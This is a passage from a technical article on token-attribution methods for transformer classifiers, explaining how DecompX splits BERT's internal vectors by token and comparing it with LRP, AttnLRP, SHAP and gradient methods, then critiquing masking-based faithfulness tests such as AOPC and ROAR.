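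A length also has no sign. If the parts were (3, 0) and (−2, 0), the second would cancel most of the first, but a norm-based method would give the second part 40% of the credit for the result.

Both methods leave out the feed-forward part of each layer because it is nonlinear. They also leave out the classification head, so replacing a sentiment head with one that recognises topics would not change the GlobEnc heat-map.

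The four GlobEnc researchers and Ehsan Aghazadeh addressed all of these problems in *DecompX*. Their main change was to keep the parts as vectors throughout the network, so that each layer can act on them as it acts on the whole vector.

### Following the parts through a layer

Call the vector at position i xᵢ, and the part of it that belongs to token k xᵢₖ. DecompX maintains the sum

xᵢ = xᵢ₁ + xᵢ₂ + … + xᵢₙ

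at every position and in every layer. At the start, each embedding belongs entirely to its own token. The parts begin to mix in the first attention step, where DecompX computes

zᵢₖ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼₖ W,

adding up the results of all the attention heads. Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, and W is the learned matrix that transforms the vectors. DecompX takes the weights from the normal run and treats them as constants.

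Take the text "not good" and suppose that an earlier layer has already mixed the two words:

| Position | Part from "not" | Part from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| "good" | (0, −2) | (6, 2) |

If [CLS] gives each position a weight of 0.5 and W leaves the vectors unchanged, the part from "not" is half of (2, 0) plus half of (0, −2), or (1, −1). The part from "good" is (3, 1). DecompX therefore still credits "not" with what it had already added to the vector at "good", whereas an attention weight would credit everything at that position to "good".

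Next comes the bias, a learned vector b that the layer adds regardless of the text. It belongs to no token, but the parts only add up to the full vector if some token receives it. DecompX divides it with a rule called AbsDot, which gives token k the fraction

ωₖ = |b · zᵢₖ| / Σₘ |b · zᵢₘ|.

With a bias of (1, 0), the dot products are 1 for "not" and 3 for "good", so "not" gets a quarter of the bias and "good" gets three quarters. Their parts become (1.25, −1) and (3.75, 1), which add up to (5, 0).

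AbsDot gives most of the bias to parts that are large and lie along its direction, and none to a padding token with no content. Because the rule uses an absolute value, a part that points directly against the bias also receives some of it. The researchers chose this rule after preliminary tests and accept that others are possible. In one of their MNLI examples, the tokens ranked in the same order with and without the biases, but the zero point moved, which shifted the line between tokens that counted for the label and those that counted against it. The sign of a small DecompX score in a heat-map may therefore depend on how the method handles the biases.

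At the residual connection, DecompX adds each token's incoming part xᵢₖ to its new part zᵢₖ. To keep the example short, we assume the incoming vector at [CLS] is zero.

Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so DecompX can subtract it from each part separately. Standard deviations do not add up in this way, so DecompX divides every part by the standard deviation s of the full vector:

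g(zᵢₖ) = γ × (zᵢₖ − mean(zᵢₖ)) / s,

where γ is a learned scale for each number. AbsDot then divides LayerNorm's own bias. In the example, the full vector (5, 0) has a standard deviation of 2.5. With γ set to 1 and no further bias, "not" gets (0.45, −0.45) and "good" gets (0.55, −0.55), which add up to the correct output of (1, −1).

Without the part from "not", however, the vector would have been (4, 1), which LayerNorm also turns into (1, −1). "Not" has a share of 45%, but removing its part at this point changes nothing, because the standard deviation shrinks too. Vectors with two numbers are an extreme case, since LayerNorm can turn them into only two different results. LayerNorm undoes a change in a vector's length but not in its direction, and removing a part from one of BERT's 768-number vectors usually changes the direction.

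This error is worth accepting because holding the standard deviation fixed leaves a total to divide among the tokens. When the standard deviation varies with the input, doubling a vector doesn't change LayerNorm's output, so the slope in the direction of the vector is practically zero. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proves that gradient times input therefore loses almost its entire total at every LayerNorm.

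In the feed-forward part, the vector passes through a matrix, an activation function and a second matrix. The matrices act on each part separately without difficulty, but the activation f does not, because f(3 − 2) is generally not f(3) + f(−2). DecompX replaces the curve with a straight line through the origin that meets it at the actual input x. The slope of this line is

θ = f(x) / x,

and DecompX multiplies every token's part by the same θ. BERT uses the GELU activation, which turns an input of 1 into 0.84. If that input consists of +3 from one token and −2 from another, the slope is 0.84 and the tokens get +2.52 and −1.68. The sum is exactly right, although the line matches the curve only at zero and at that one input.

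This works for activation functions that output zero at zero and never fall as the input rises. GELU breaks the second condition slightly for some negative inputs, which the researchers ignore because the values are small. GELU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, so the slope used here, output divided by input, is still never negative. After the second matrix and its bias, DecompX handles the remaining residual connection and LayerNorm as before, then moves to the next layer.

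### From the final vector to the logits

After twelve layers, DecompX has one part per token of the final vector at [CLS]. Standard BERT software passes this vector through one more layer, the pooler, before multiplying it by the table of class weights. The pooler's activation is tanh, which flattens out at −1 and +1, and DecompX uses the same line through the origin there. The result is one list of scores for each class c, with

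y_c = y_c1 + y_c2 + … + y_cn,

where y_c is the logit of that class and y_ck is the share of token k.

A separate list for each class can clear up a misleading highlight. In one MNLI example, the classifier predicted that the first sentence implied the second, and methods that ignore the classification head highlighted the words "or bolted". DecompX showed that these words mattered for a different label, contradiction.

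SHAP scores add up to the change in the logit from a fully masked text. DecompX doesn't compare the text with a masked one, so its scores add up to the logit itself. Suppose the logit for "positive" is 2.0 for a review and 1.5 when all its tokens are masked. SHAP divides 0.5 among the tokens, while DecompX divides the full 2.0, which includes any tendency the classifier has to predict "positive" without evidence. DecompX also assigns some of the total to [CLS] and the separator, which a heat map may not display.

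This also means that scores for one class can contain amounts with no effect on the prediction. If the classification head adds 10 to both logits, the probabilities and the gap between the logits stay the same, but DecompX distributes an extra 10 points among the tokens in each class's list. To find out why the classifier chose one label over another, it is better to subtract the other label's scores from those of the chosen label, which cancels any amount common to both.

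### A token that switches a neuron off

The straight line can give misleading scores when tokens push in opposite directions. For example, a neuron might use ReLU, a simpler activation that replaces negative inputs with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. If token A contributes +3 to the neuron's input and token B contributes −4, the input is −1 and the output is 0. The slope is then 0 / −1 = 0, so DecompX gives both tokens a score of 0.

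Yet hiding B would raise the output from 0 to 3. To compute the Shapley values, we reveal the tokens in both orders. If A comes first, it adds 3 and B then takes 3 away. If B comes first, neither token changes the output. Averaging over the two orders gives +1.5 for A and −1.5 for B. Both methods' scores sum to 0, but only SHAP's show that B prevented the neuron from firing.

With GELU, the problem is milder. An input of −1 gives an output of about −0.16, so the slope is 0.16 instead of 0.

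| Score at this neuron | Token A (+3) | Token B (−4) |
|---|---|---|
| DecompX, ReLU | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, ReLU | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| DecompX, GELU | +0.48 | −0.63 |
| Shapley value, GELU | +1.42 | −1.58 |
| Drop in output when hidden, GELU | −0.16 | −3.15 |

The signs are now right, but the scores are less than half as large as the Shapley values. A reader also could not easily tell from B's score that hiding B would raise the output by more than 3.

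A classifier might handle negation with a neuron that "good" activates and "not" suppresses. In "not good", that neuron is nearly off and passes on almost nothing from either word. DecompX would give "not" little credit for this, even though the suppression may be why the review did not get a positive label. Other neurons may respond directly to "not good", and "not" would get credit through those, so its final score depends on how the classifier represents the phrase.

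The same rule can also make scores too large. Suppose token A contributes +10 to the input of a tanh neuron and token B contributes −9. The input is then 1 and the output is 0.76, so the rule assigns +7.6 to A and −6.9 to B. Neither token could change the output by more than 2, because tanh stays between −1 and +1. The Shapley values are +1.38 for A and −0.62 for B. Very large scores of opposite sign in a DecompX heat-map may therefore result from cancellation inside the network.

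The line works well when tokens push in the same direction. If A and B each add +5 to the input of a tanh neuron, the output is practically 1 and each token gets half, which is also its Shapley value. The neuron is saturated, so the gradient is almost zero and hiding either token barely changes the output.

### Words that redirect attention

Because DecompX holds the attention weights constant, it also misses the effect a word can have on the prediction by changing where attention goes. Consider the sentence "The plot is dull but the acting is superb." Suppose "dull" contributes −2 times its attention weight to a score at [CLS], and "superb" contributes +2 times its weight. Without "but", both weights are 0.5 and the contributions sum to 0. With "but", "superb" gets a weight of 0.9 and "dull" gets 0.1, so the sum is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6.

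DecompX gives "superb" +1.8, "dull" −0.2 and "but" 0, even though the total of 1.6 would drop to 0 without "but". The word "but" may have influenced the attention weights by adding something to the vector at "superb" in an earlier layer. DecompX attributes that addition to "but". However, if the later layer uses the addition only to compute attention weights, the matrix W removes it from the vectors that the layer sums, so it contributes nothing to the score for "but".

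In a real classifier, most words probably both carry content of their own and change the attention to other words. DecompX measures the first effect. Its scores are still meaningful if we specify what we want to know. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test an explanation by altering words. Fixed routing keeps the attention weights from the original text, and dynamic routing recomputes them. DecompX fits fixed routing because it measures what the words contribute given the original attention weights. A developer who wants to know how deleting "but" from the review would change the prediction needs dynamic routing.

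### The same shares computed backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, dates from 2015, when researchers developed it for image classifiers. It starts from the logit and works back towards the input. At each step, it divides a neuron's score among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ.

Here zᵢⱼ is neuron i's contribution to neuron j's input, zⱼ is j's total input, and R is the score. *XAI for Transformers* extended LRP to transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, by treating attention weights and LayerNorm's standard deviation as constants. At an activation function, LRP passes the score through unchanged.

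DecompX makes nearly the same choices. Once the attention weights, standard deviations and slopes are held constant, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain, so a token's share is its embedding multiplied by the gradient. Leila Arras and colleagues proved in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that LRP amounts to gradient times input on such a network. Without the biases, DecompX's equations lead to the same scores. DecompX computes them forwards, with a separate vector for every token, while LRP needs one forward and one backward pass.

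Apart from the biases, a token's DecompX score is the amount the logit would fall if the token's embedding became zero while every attention weight, standard deviation and slope stayed the same. No real edit to the text does this, so the score does not predict how much the logit would change if someone deleted the word.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, drops the assumption of fixed attention. When the network multiplies an attention weight by a vector, AttnLRP gives half of the attribution score to each. It then passes the weight's half back through softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, to the vectors that produced those attention scores. In the example with "but", the weights get half of 1.6, or 0.8. If the attention scores were 2.2 for "superb" and 0 for "dull", AttnLRP's rule for softmax would pass on 0.4 out of the 0.8. "But" can get some of that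 0.4, which is much less than the 1.6 that depends on it.

The other 0.4 is missing from the total. Arras and colleagues justify this by comparing softmax to a bias, because softmax produces weights even when all its inputs are zero.

Splitting products in half also makes the attributions depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes 2 × 3 first, AttnLRP's rule assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the three numbers. If it computes 3 × 4 first, the rule assigns 12, 6 and 6. The function and its output are the same in both cases, and setting any of the numbers to zero would lower the result by 24. Two programmers could therefore implement the same model in different ways and get different explanations.

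You et al. then tested both kinds of LRP on BERT classifiers for SST and IMDB reviews, judging them against the change in output when one word is missing. LRP with fixed attention matched this change better than AttnLRP did. This is surprising, because the classifier recomputes its attention when a word is missing, and only AttnLRP tries to account for that. The advantage of fixed attention came mainly from the middle and later layers, while in earlier layers AttnLRP's treatment could be more helpful. You et al. suspect that the softmax rule is the cause, because it relies on the slope at the current attention weights and can be very inaccurate when removing a word changes them a lot.

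Ignoring how words redirect attention may therefore do less harm than estimating it badly. But the benchmark removes one word at a time, so it can miss the importance of words that duplicate each other, such as "superb" and "wonderful". AttnLRP also does better than LRP with fixed attention when researchers remove or add many words in order of importance, as You and colleagues acknowledge.

### Finding the subject of a verb

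Arras and colleagues compared these methods on a grammatical task in which the relevant word is known. They took about 29,000 natural sentences in which a language model has to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The right form depends on the subject, which a grammar parser identified. They used each method to explain the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and included only sentences that the model got right.

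The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. It does not include DecompX, but the LRP row is the best available guide to how DecompX would do, since LRP's equations match those of DecompX without biases. ALTI-Logit, a successor to ALTI, divides the logit. It also holds attention constant, but does not trace the output of the feed-forward parts back to other tokens.

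| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-3 1B | LLaMA-3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP (fixed attention) | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| ALTI-Logit (fixed attention) | – | – | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
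| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

On BERT, dropping the fixed-attention assumption raised the hit rate from 0.69 to 0.78 in the base model and from 0.56 to 0.64 in the large one. The gain was even larger on LLaMA-3, but on GPT-2 the methods that kept attention fixed did better. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ so much even though most of their components are similar.

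The results for BERT seem to conflict with those of You and colleagues, possibly because the tasks differ. To choose the right verb form, a model has to find the subject among other nouns, and it may rely largely on attention to do so. Sentiment may depend more on what each word contributes on its own. Neither experiment tests this explanation.

The plain gradient did as well as AttnLRP on BERT base but barely beat random scores on LLaMA-3, so its success with planted words in BERT is no reason to trust it in a newer model. Gradient times input did poorly on every model. LRP, which uses the same formula after holding a few quantities constant, did much better on all of them.

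Even the better methods spread their scores widely. On BERT base, the subject received only 21% of all positive scores from LRP and 26% from AttnLRP, compared with 4% for random scores. Some of the scores on other words may be correct, because the parser identifies only the word that determines the grammar, while a model can also take clues from a determiner or another verb.

A mistake in such labels can change the results considerably. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier version of the benchmark had marked the first subject in each sentence as correct, even when it belonged to a different verb. Correcting the labels raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small, measured as the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank, from about 0.60 to 0.81.

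### DecompX on images

Two later papers examined DecompX itself, and Mohammad Taher Pilehvar, one of its inventors, is a co-author of both. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, tested it without biases on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat them as tokens. They hid the highest-ranked patches first and scored each method by how much the model's accuracy suffered. Averaged over seven large models, with higher scores better, the results were:

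| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 25.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.1 |
| LRP (fixed attention) | 39.8 |
| DecompX without biases | 42.0 |
| AttnLRP | 44.9 |
| Libra gradient times input | 45.1 |
| Libra FullGrad+ | 64.2 |

DecompX clearly beat integrated gradients but was far from the best. Raw attention weights scored higher, averaging 42.6 against 40.4 for DecompX on the six models where the researchers could compute both. The case against attention weights as explanations, which rests on text models, therefore does not fully carry over to images.

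The "Libra" methods are ordinary gradient methods that hold some quantities constant in the backward pass: the attention weights, LayerNorm's standard deviation and the factor by which GELU multiplies its input. That factor is exactly DecompX's slope f(x)/x. Libra gradient times input should therefore give the same scores as DecompX without biases, and on six of the seven models their results differed by at most 1.6 points. On the seventh, EVA2-S, the Libra version scored 64.1 and DecompX 46.8. EVA2-S multiplies two branches of its feed-forward part, and DecompX's published equations have no rule for such a product, which probably explains the gap.

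LRP with fixed attention should also have matched DecompX, but its scores ranged from 10.6 points below DecompX's to 9.1 above. Implementations differ from the equations. For example, according to Arras and colleagues, early LRP software for transformers did not pass scores back through the feed-forward activation. Users can't tell from a method's name what such software holds constant, so it is worth checking.

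Libra FullGrad+ did so much better because it also adds up scores from the biases and vectors in every layer, instead of tracing everything back to the input. Mehri and colleagues removed its components one by one on EVA2-S, where the complete method scored 71.7. The score fell to 49.9 when they let the gradient pass through LayerNorm's standard deviation, and to 65.2 when they let it pass through the attention weights. Removing the rule for simple activations made almost no difference (71.6). On these images, DecompX's assumptions about LayerNorm and attention improved the rankings, even though they ignore how the input affects the standard deviation and the attention weights.

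The experiment also shows how much bias AbsDot may have to distribute among the tokens. Without biases, the DecompX scores missed the model's output by 11.3 on average for the large standard vision transformer and by 911 for EVA2-S, where the product of the two branches may also contribute to the gap. The complete version would close the gap, but only by dividing the biases among the tokens by convention, since no token produced them.

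### Time, memory and newer models

DecompX stores a separate part for every token at every position. A 15-token review needs 225 vectors per layer instead of 15, and a text of 512 tokens needs 262,144. Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, measured the time in seconds to explain one text with BERT:

| Tokens | Size of the gradient | Integrated gradients | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|
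| 40 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 120 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| 360 | 0.76 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| 512 | 0.78 | 1.79 | 2.36 |

DecompX took the least time of the three on a single short review, but its greater memory use matters more. At 512 tokens, a graphics processor with 48 GB could explain 100 texts at once with gradients but only one with DecompX. With full batches, the gradient took 0.0076 seconds per text, about 1/300 of the time DecompX took. For a large collection of long texts, gradient times input with the same quantities held constant would be a better choice if the user can do without the biases.

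Abbasi and colleagues call DecompX the state of the art among methods that split internal vectors, but note that its rules apply mainly to BERT-like models. They did not run it on LLaMA 2, where the rules may not fit and the method could need more memory than most available hardware has. *DePass* (2025) extends the idea to models that generate text and splits the feed-forward part more finely.

Abbasi and colleagues also found DecompX weaker on STS-B, a task in which BERT rates the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. Even ranking tokens by the length of their input embeddings, without running the rest of the network, did slightly better. But in this test they used the norms of the final parts instead of passing those parts through the layer that produces the rating. This discards the signs and the link to the output, both of which DecompX had added to GlobEnc. The rating is a single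 number, like a logit, so they could have divided it with the usual equations.

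## Masking the highlighted words: DecompX's results and what such tests measure

The main evidence for DecompX comes from masking tests. Researchers hide the tokens that a method ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls. If the method found the words the classifier relied on, the fall should be large. In 2023, DecompX did far better on such tests than the methods it was compared with, but the comparison left out SHAP and LIME and favored signed scores. More generally, a text full of masks may confuse a classifier whichever words are hidden.

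### Removing the top words, or keeping only those

Let ŷ be the class that the classifier predicts for the full text x, and p(ŷ | x) its probability. Two measures are common:

- comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without its top-ranked tokens)
- sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | only the top-ranked tokens of x)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should preserve the prediction. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, average each measure over removing or keeping 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens.

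AOPC, short for "area over the perturbation curve", is the same drop as comprehensiveness, averaged over N texts:

AOPC(K) = (1/N) Σ [ p(ŷ | xᵢ) − p(ŷ | xᵢ with its top K% masked) ].

Researchers usually average this over several values of K. Some also mask the lowest-ranked tokens first, in which case a low AOPC is better.

The toy sentiment model from the first section (0.9 for "very good", otherwise 0.7 for "nice", otherwise 0.6 for "good", otherwise 0) shows how the measures work. Shapley values rank "good" first, "nice" second and "very" third. Ranking the words by the effect of hiding each one alone puts "good" and "very" in a tie for first place and "nice" last. The table breaks the tie by listing "good" first.

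| Drop from 0.9 | Shapley ranking | Ranking by hiding one word |
|---|---|---|
| top word masked | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| top two masked | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| average (comprehensiveness) | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| only the top word kept | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| only the top two kept | 0.2 | 0 |
| average (sufficiency) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The Shapley ranking does better on comprehensiveness, because masking "good" and "nice" leaves no evidence for the prediction, while the other ranking does better on sufficiency, because "very good" alone produces the full score. Which ranking does better therefore depends on the measure, even with a model this simple and two exact rankings.

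### DecompX's results in 2023

*DecompX* reports tests on BERT classifiers fine-tuned for four tasks: SST-2, MNLI, the hate-speech dataset HateXplain, and QNLI, in which the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question. The researchers masked the highest-ranked tokens and averaged the results over all masking levels. Each cell below gives the classifier's accuracy after masking, which should be low, followed by the AOPC, which should be high.

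| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 67.14% (0.307) | 48.07% (0.498) | 64.93% (0.342) | 47.65% (0.401) |
| ALTI | 57.65% (0.416) | 45.89% (0.515) | 63.85% (0.355) | 43.30% (0.469) |
| Gradient times input | 66.69% (0.310) | 44.21% (0.544) | 62.93% (0.366) | 46.28% (0.433) |
| Integrated gradients | 64.48% (0.340) | 40.80% (0.579) | 61.12% (0.381) | 45.19% (0.445) |
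| DecompX | 40.80% (0.627) | 32.64% (0.703) | 57.50% (0.453) | 38.71% (0.612) |

DecompX came first on every dataset, and on SST-2 its AOPC was about 50% higher than that of ALTI, the next best method. It also did best when the researchers masked the lowest-ranked tokens. With only its top 10% of tokens left, accuracy on SST-2 fell by 2.64 percentage points from 92.89%. Accuracy fell by 7.34 points with the best other method that splits internal vectors, and by 15.6 with the best gradient method.

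In a further test, the researchers trained a new BERT on only the top 20% of tokens for single sentences and the top 40% for pairs. DecompX's selections again gave the best results, scoring 92.20 on SST-2, compared with 88.30 for ALTI and 64.56 for integrated gradients. On HateXplain, its lead over ALTI was small, at 66.34 to 64.67.

The paper's RoBERTa results, on SST-2 and MNLI, appear only as curves. The researchers describe DecompX as consistently ahead across datasets and models. They also report that Value Zeroing, a method that sets a token's value vectors to zero and measures how much the other vectors change, did poorly on RoBERTa. They attribute this to its use of rollout and to an earlier evaluation that removed only one word at a time, which can miss words that duplicate each other.

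They then removed parts of DecompX to see which mattered. The last row of the table, a version of GlobEnc that includes the feed-forward part, is for comparison.

| AOPC | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| Without the feed-forward part | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Without the classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
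| GlobEnc with the feed-forward part | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |

Leaving out the biases slightly improved the scores on three of the four datasets, so the rule for dividing them mainly sets the zero point rather than improving the ranking. The feed-forward part made a large difference on SST-2 but almost none on QNLI.

The last two rows come closest to isolating DecompX's central idea, which is to keep each token's contribution as a vector instead of reducing it to one number per layer. Both versions include the feed-forward part but not the classification head. Keeping the vectors raised AOPC by 0.026 to 0.058 on three datasets but lowered it by 0.038 on SST-2. Most of DecompX's lead therefore depends on carrying the vectors through the classification head, which it can do only because it kept them.

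### Missing and weakened rivals

*DecompX* leaves out SHAP and LIME because of "documented inefficiencies and reliability issues", citing a 2020 study by Atanasova and colleagues. It adds that gradient-based methods have consistently proved more faithful than methods that perturb the input.

The complaint about computation is reasonable for long texts, where 25 random orders can take three minutes, but much weaker for SST-2, whose sentences average about 20 tokens. Shapley value sampling with 25 orders would need 477 model calls for a sentence of that length. The 872 sentences of the development set would need about 416,000 calls, which is a modest job for one graphics processor.

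The claim about faithfulness is too strong. In the tests with planted shortcuts, LIME found the planted tokens in BERT far more reliably than gradient times input or integrated gradients did. SHAP would probably also have done well in a masking test, since it computes its scores from masked texts. The 2023 results don't show that DecompX would do better than SHAP.

The settings used for integrated gradients put it at a disadvantage. The researchers used a step size of 0.1, or ten steps between the baseline and the text, although the method's inventors found that it usually needed 20 to 300. The researchers then took the L2 norm of each token's vector, which discards the sign. The table also omits the plain gradient norm, the best method for planted words in BERT.

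The results also lack a random ranking for comparison. Masking half of a review at random would lower the classifier's confidence too, so without that baseline we can't tell how much of an AOPC of 0.340 comes from finding the right words.

### Words that opposed the prediction

DecompX has a further advantage because its scores have a sign. Suppose a classifier computes the gap between the positive and negative logits by adding up each word's contribution. In a mostly favourable review, "superb" contributes +3, "fine" +1 and "dull" −2. The gap is 2, so the probability of "positive" is 88%.

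A signed method ranks "superb" first, "fine" second and "dull" last. An unsigned method ranks by size, so "dull" comes second.

| Masked | Signed ranking: probability left | Unsigned ranking: probability left |
|---|---|---|
| top word | 27% | 27% |
| top two words | 12% | 73% |

Masking "dull" removes evidence against the prediction, so the probability goes back up. The average drop over the two steps is 0.69 for the signed ranking and 0.38 for the unsigned one, even though both methods measured every word's contribution perfectly.

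This is an inference from the design of the test, and the researchers did not measure the size of the effect, but two of their results fit it well. Accuracy on SST-2 fell to 40.80% with DecompX, below the roughly 50% that a classifier would get by guessing between two balanced classes. The remaining words must often have pushed the classifier towards the wrong label. And when the researchers masked DecompX's lowest-ranked tokens, AOPC on SST-2 was −0.001, so losing those tokens did not lower the classifier's confidence on average. For the other methods, AOPC was between 0.040 and 0.111.

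The results for DecompX without the classification head suggest the same thing. This version uses norms, which have no sign, and its AOPC was close to that of integrated gradients on MNLI, QNLI and HateXplain and lower on SST-2. However, removing the head also removes the link to a particular class, so this comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of losing the sign. Ranking tokens by the absolute value of the full DecompX scores would separate them, with almost no extra work.

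The sign also helps in the test that trained a new BERT on the top tokens. If the classifier calls a mixed review positive, a signed method keeps the praise and drops the criticism, which makes the label easy to guess. But ALTI, whose scores are unsigned, reached 88.30 on SST-2, so the sign can't be the main reason for DecompX's success there.

A developer needs signed scores to know which words supported a label, so a method that gets the signs right deserves credit. But integrated gradients and gradient times input normally produce signed scores too, and in this comparison only DecompX kept them. Keeping the signs might not have helped the other methods much, since gradient times input often gave planted words the wrong sign in BERT.

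*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* also found that SHAP scores correlated moderately with the size of an intervention's effect (0.256 and 0.279 for two kinds of probe) but hardly at all with its direction (−0.054 and −0.157). That experiment scored internal features of GPT-2 Small rather than tokens, so it is not direct evidence about highlighted words.

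### Later comparisons

Independent tests of DecompX on text are rare. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) includes one, done to check the tools for another experiment. It used BigBird-RoBERTa, a RoBERTa variant for long texts, trained on SST-2, and normalised versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measure each drop relative to the drop when all the tokens are removed.

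ALTI, DecompX with the classification head and DecompX without it did best, ahead of gradient times input, attention weights from the top layer, and attention rollout. This supports the 2023 results, but only against weak methods, since SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and the gradient norm were not tested. It also makes the role of signs less clear, because DecompX without the head gives unsigned scores and was still among the best three. On BERT, the same version had done worse on SST-2 than any method in the 2023 comparison. Ferreira and colleagues published these results only as curves and did not discuss the discrepancy, which may come from the different classifier.

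Ferreira and colleagues' main experiment shows why it can be useful to check attention weights against a second attribution method. They trained classifiers to put their top-layer attention on words that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. Agreement between attention and the annotations, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, rose from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement for DecompX's scores barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4. They conclude that the classifier met the training objective in its top layer without relying more on the marked words.

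### When the mask does the damage

The main objection to all these tests is that masked texts are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything the classifier was trained on. If confidence falls after half the words are replaced with [MASK], the drop may be due to losing words the classifier relied on, or to the unfamiliar input itself.

The DecompX researchers replaced words with [MASK] instead of deleting them because BERT's pre-training included that token. That pre-training is of limited help in a masking test. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* points out that masked language models are usually pre-trained with only 12% or 15% of tokens masked, while a masking test masks up to 100%, and that fine-tuning probably makes them lose the ability to handle the mask.

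Hase and colleagues state the objection more carefully. They argue that, for a single trained classifier, replacing the words clearly caused the drop. The problem is how people interpret the drop, because they expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, but the classifier's response to unfamiliar inputs depends largely on the random starting weights and other training settings.

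Their example is a BERT trained to rate single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the word with [MASK] always leaves a lone [MASK], and nothing in the training data determined the output for that input. Suppose the classifier gives "superb" a probability of 0.95 and a lone [MASK] 0.5. The importance of "superb" is then 0.45. After another training run, the classifier might still give "superb" 0.95 but give a lone [MASK] 0.9. The importance would then be 0.05, although both classifiers learned the same thing about "superb".

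In a comparison like DecompX's, every method masks the same number of tokens and is tested on the same classifier, so much of the general damage from masking should affect them all equally. A lead as large as the one on SST-2 is unlikely to come from that damage alone. But masking some tokens may do more damage than masking others. A method could score better by ranking a sentence's only verb highly, whether or not the verb mattered to the sentiment.

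### Retraining, or training with masks from the start

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They remove the supposedly important features from the whole training set, train a new model on what remains and measure its accuracy. The new model was trained on damaged inputs, so if its accuracy falls more than it does after random removal, that should mean the removed features were informative.

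ROAR handles duplicated evidence poorly. If most favourable reviews contain both "superb" and "wonderful", a method that correctly identifies "superb" looks useless, because the retrained model learns to rely on "wonderful". A recursive version from 2022 fixes this by recomputing the scores after each round of masking, so "wonderful" can rank first once "superb" is masked. Its developers concluded that faithfulness varies with both the model and the task.

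*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, which shares its first author with the recursive version, lists the problems that remain. Retraining produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. The masks can also give away the label. If a method highlights the praise in positive reviews, masking it leaves mostly criticism, and the new model can learn that leftover criticism means "positive". Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since testing nine methods on 16 datasets with five seeds, at masking levels from 10% to 90%, would require about 6,500 retrained models.

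The researchers instead prepare the classifier for masks during fine-tuning. In half of every training batch, they mask a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all. They leave the other half intact to preserve accuracy on unmasked text. They then check that the internal vectors of masked test texts are statistically similar to those of masked validation texts, and run the recursive masking test without retraining. The experiment described above requires 80 fine-tuned models for each model size.

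They tested RoBERTa in two sizes. Methods that mask words were generally more faithful than gradient-based methods. Training with masks made the masking methods consistently more faithful and improved some gradient methods. The statistical check can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that there are none.

Hase and colleagues had tried a similar idea in 2021, adding a heavily masked copy of every training text with the same label. This made classifiers much more robust to masked inputs but lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. They also compared several ways of removing words from the input. Some disturbed the classifier less than others, but none helped nearly as much as the change in training.

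Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend the approach from fine-tuning to a language model's original training. They write for Guide Labs, which is presenting its own model, Steerling-8B, and they argue that a masking score is valid only if the model was trained on masked inputs. Steerling-8B was trained to restore texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked, so a text with missing words resembles its training data.

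This is the most convincing reply to the objection, but it only helps people who can still choose how to train their model. An auditor who receives a finished BERT classifier can't use it, and results from a specially trained classifier may not apply to the one the auditor has.

### Ceilings that depend on the classifier

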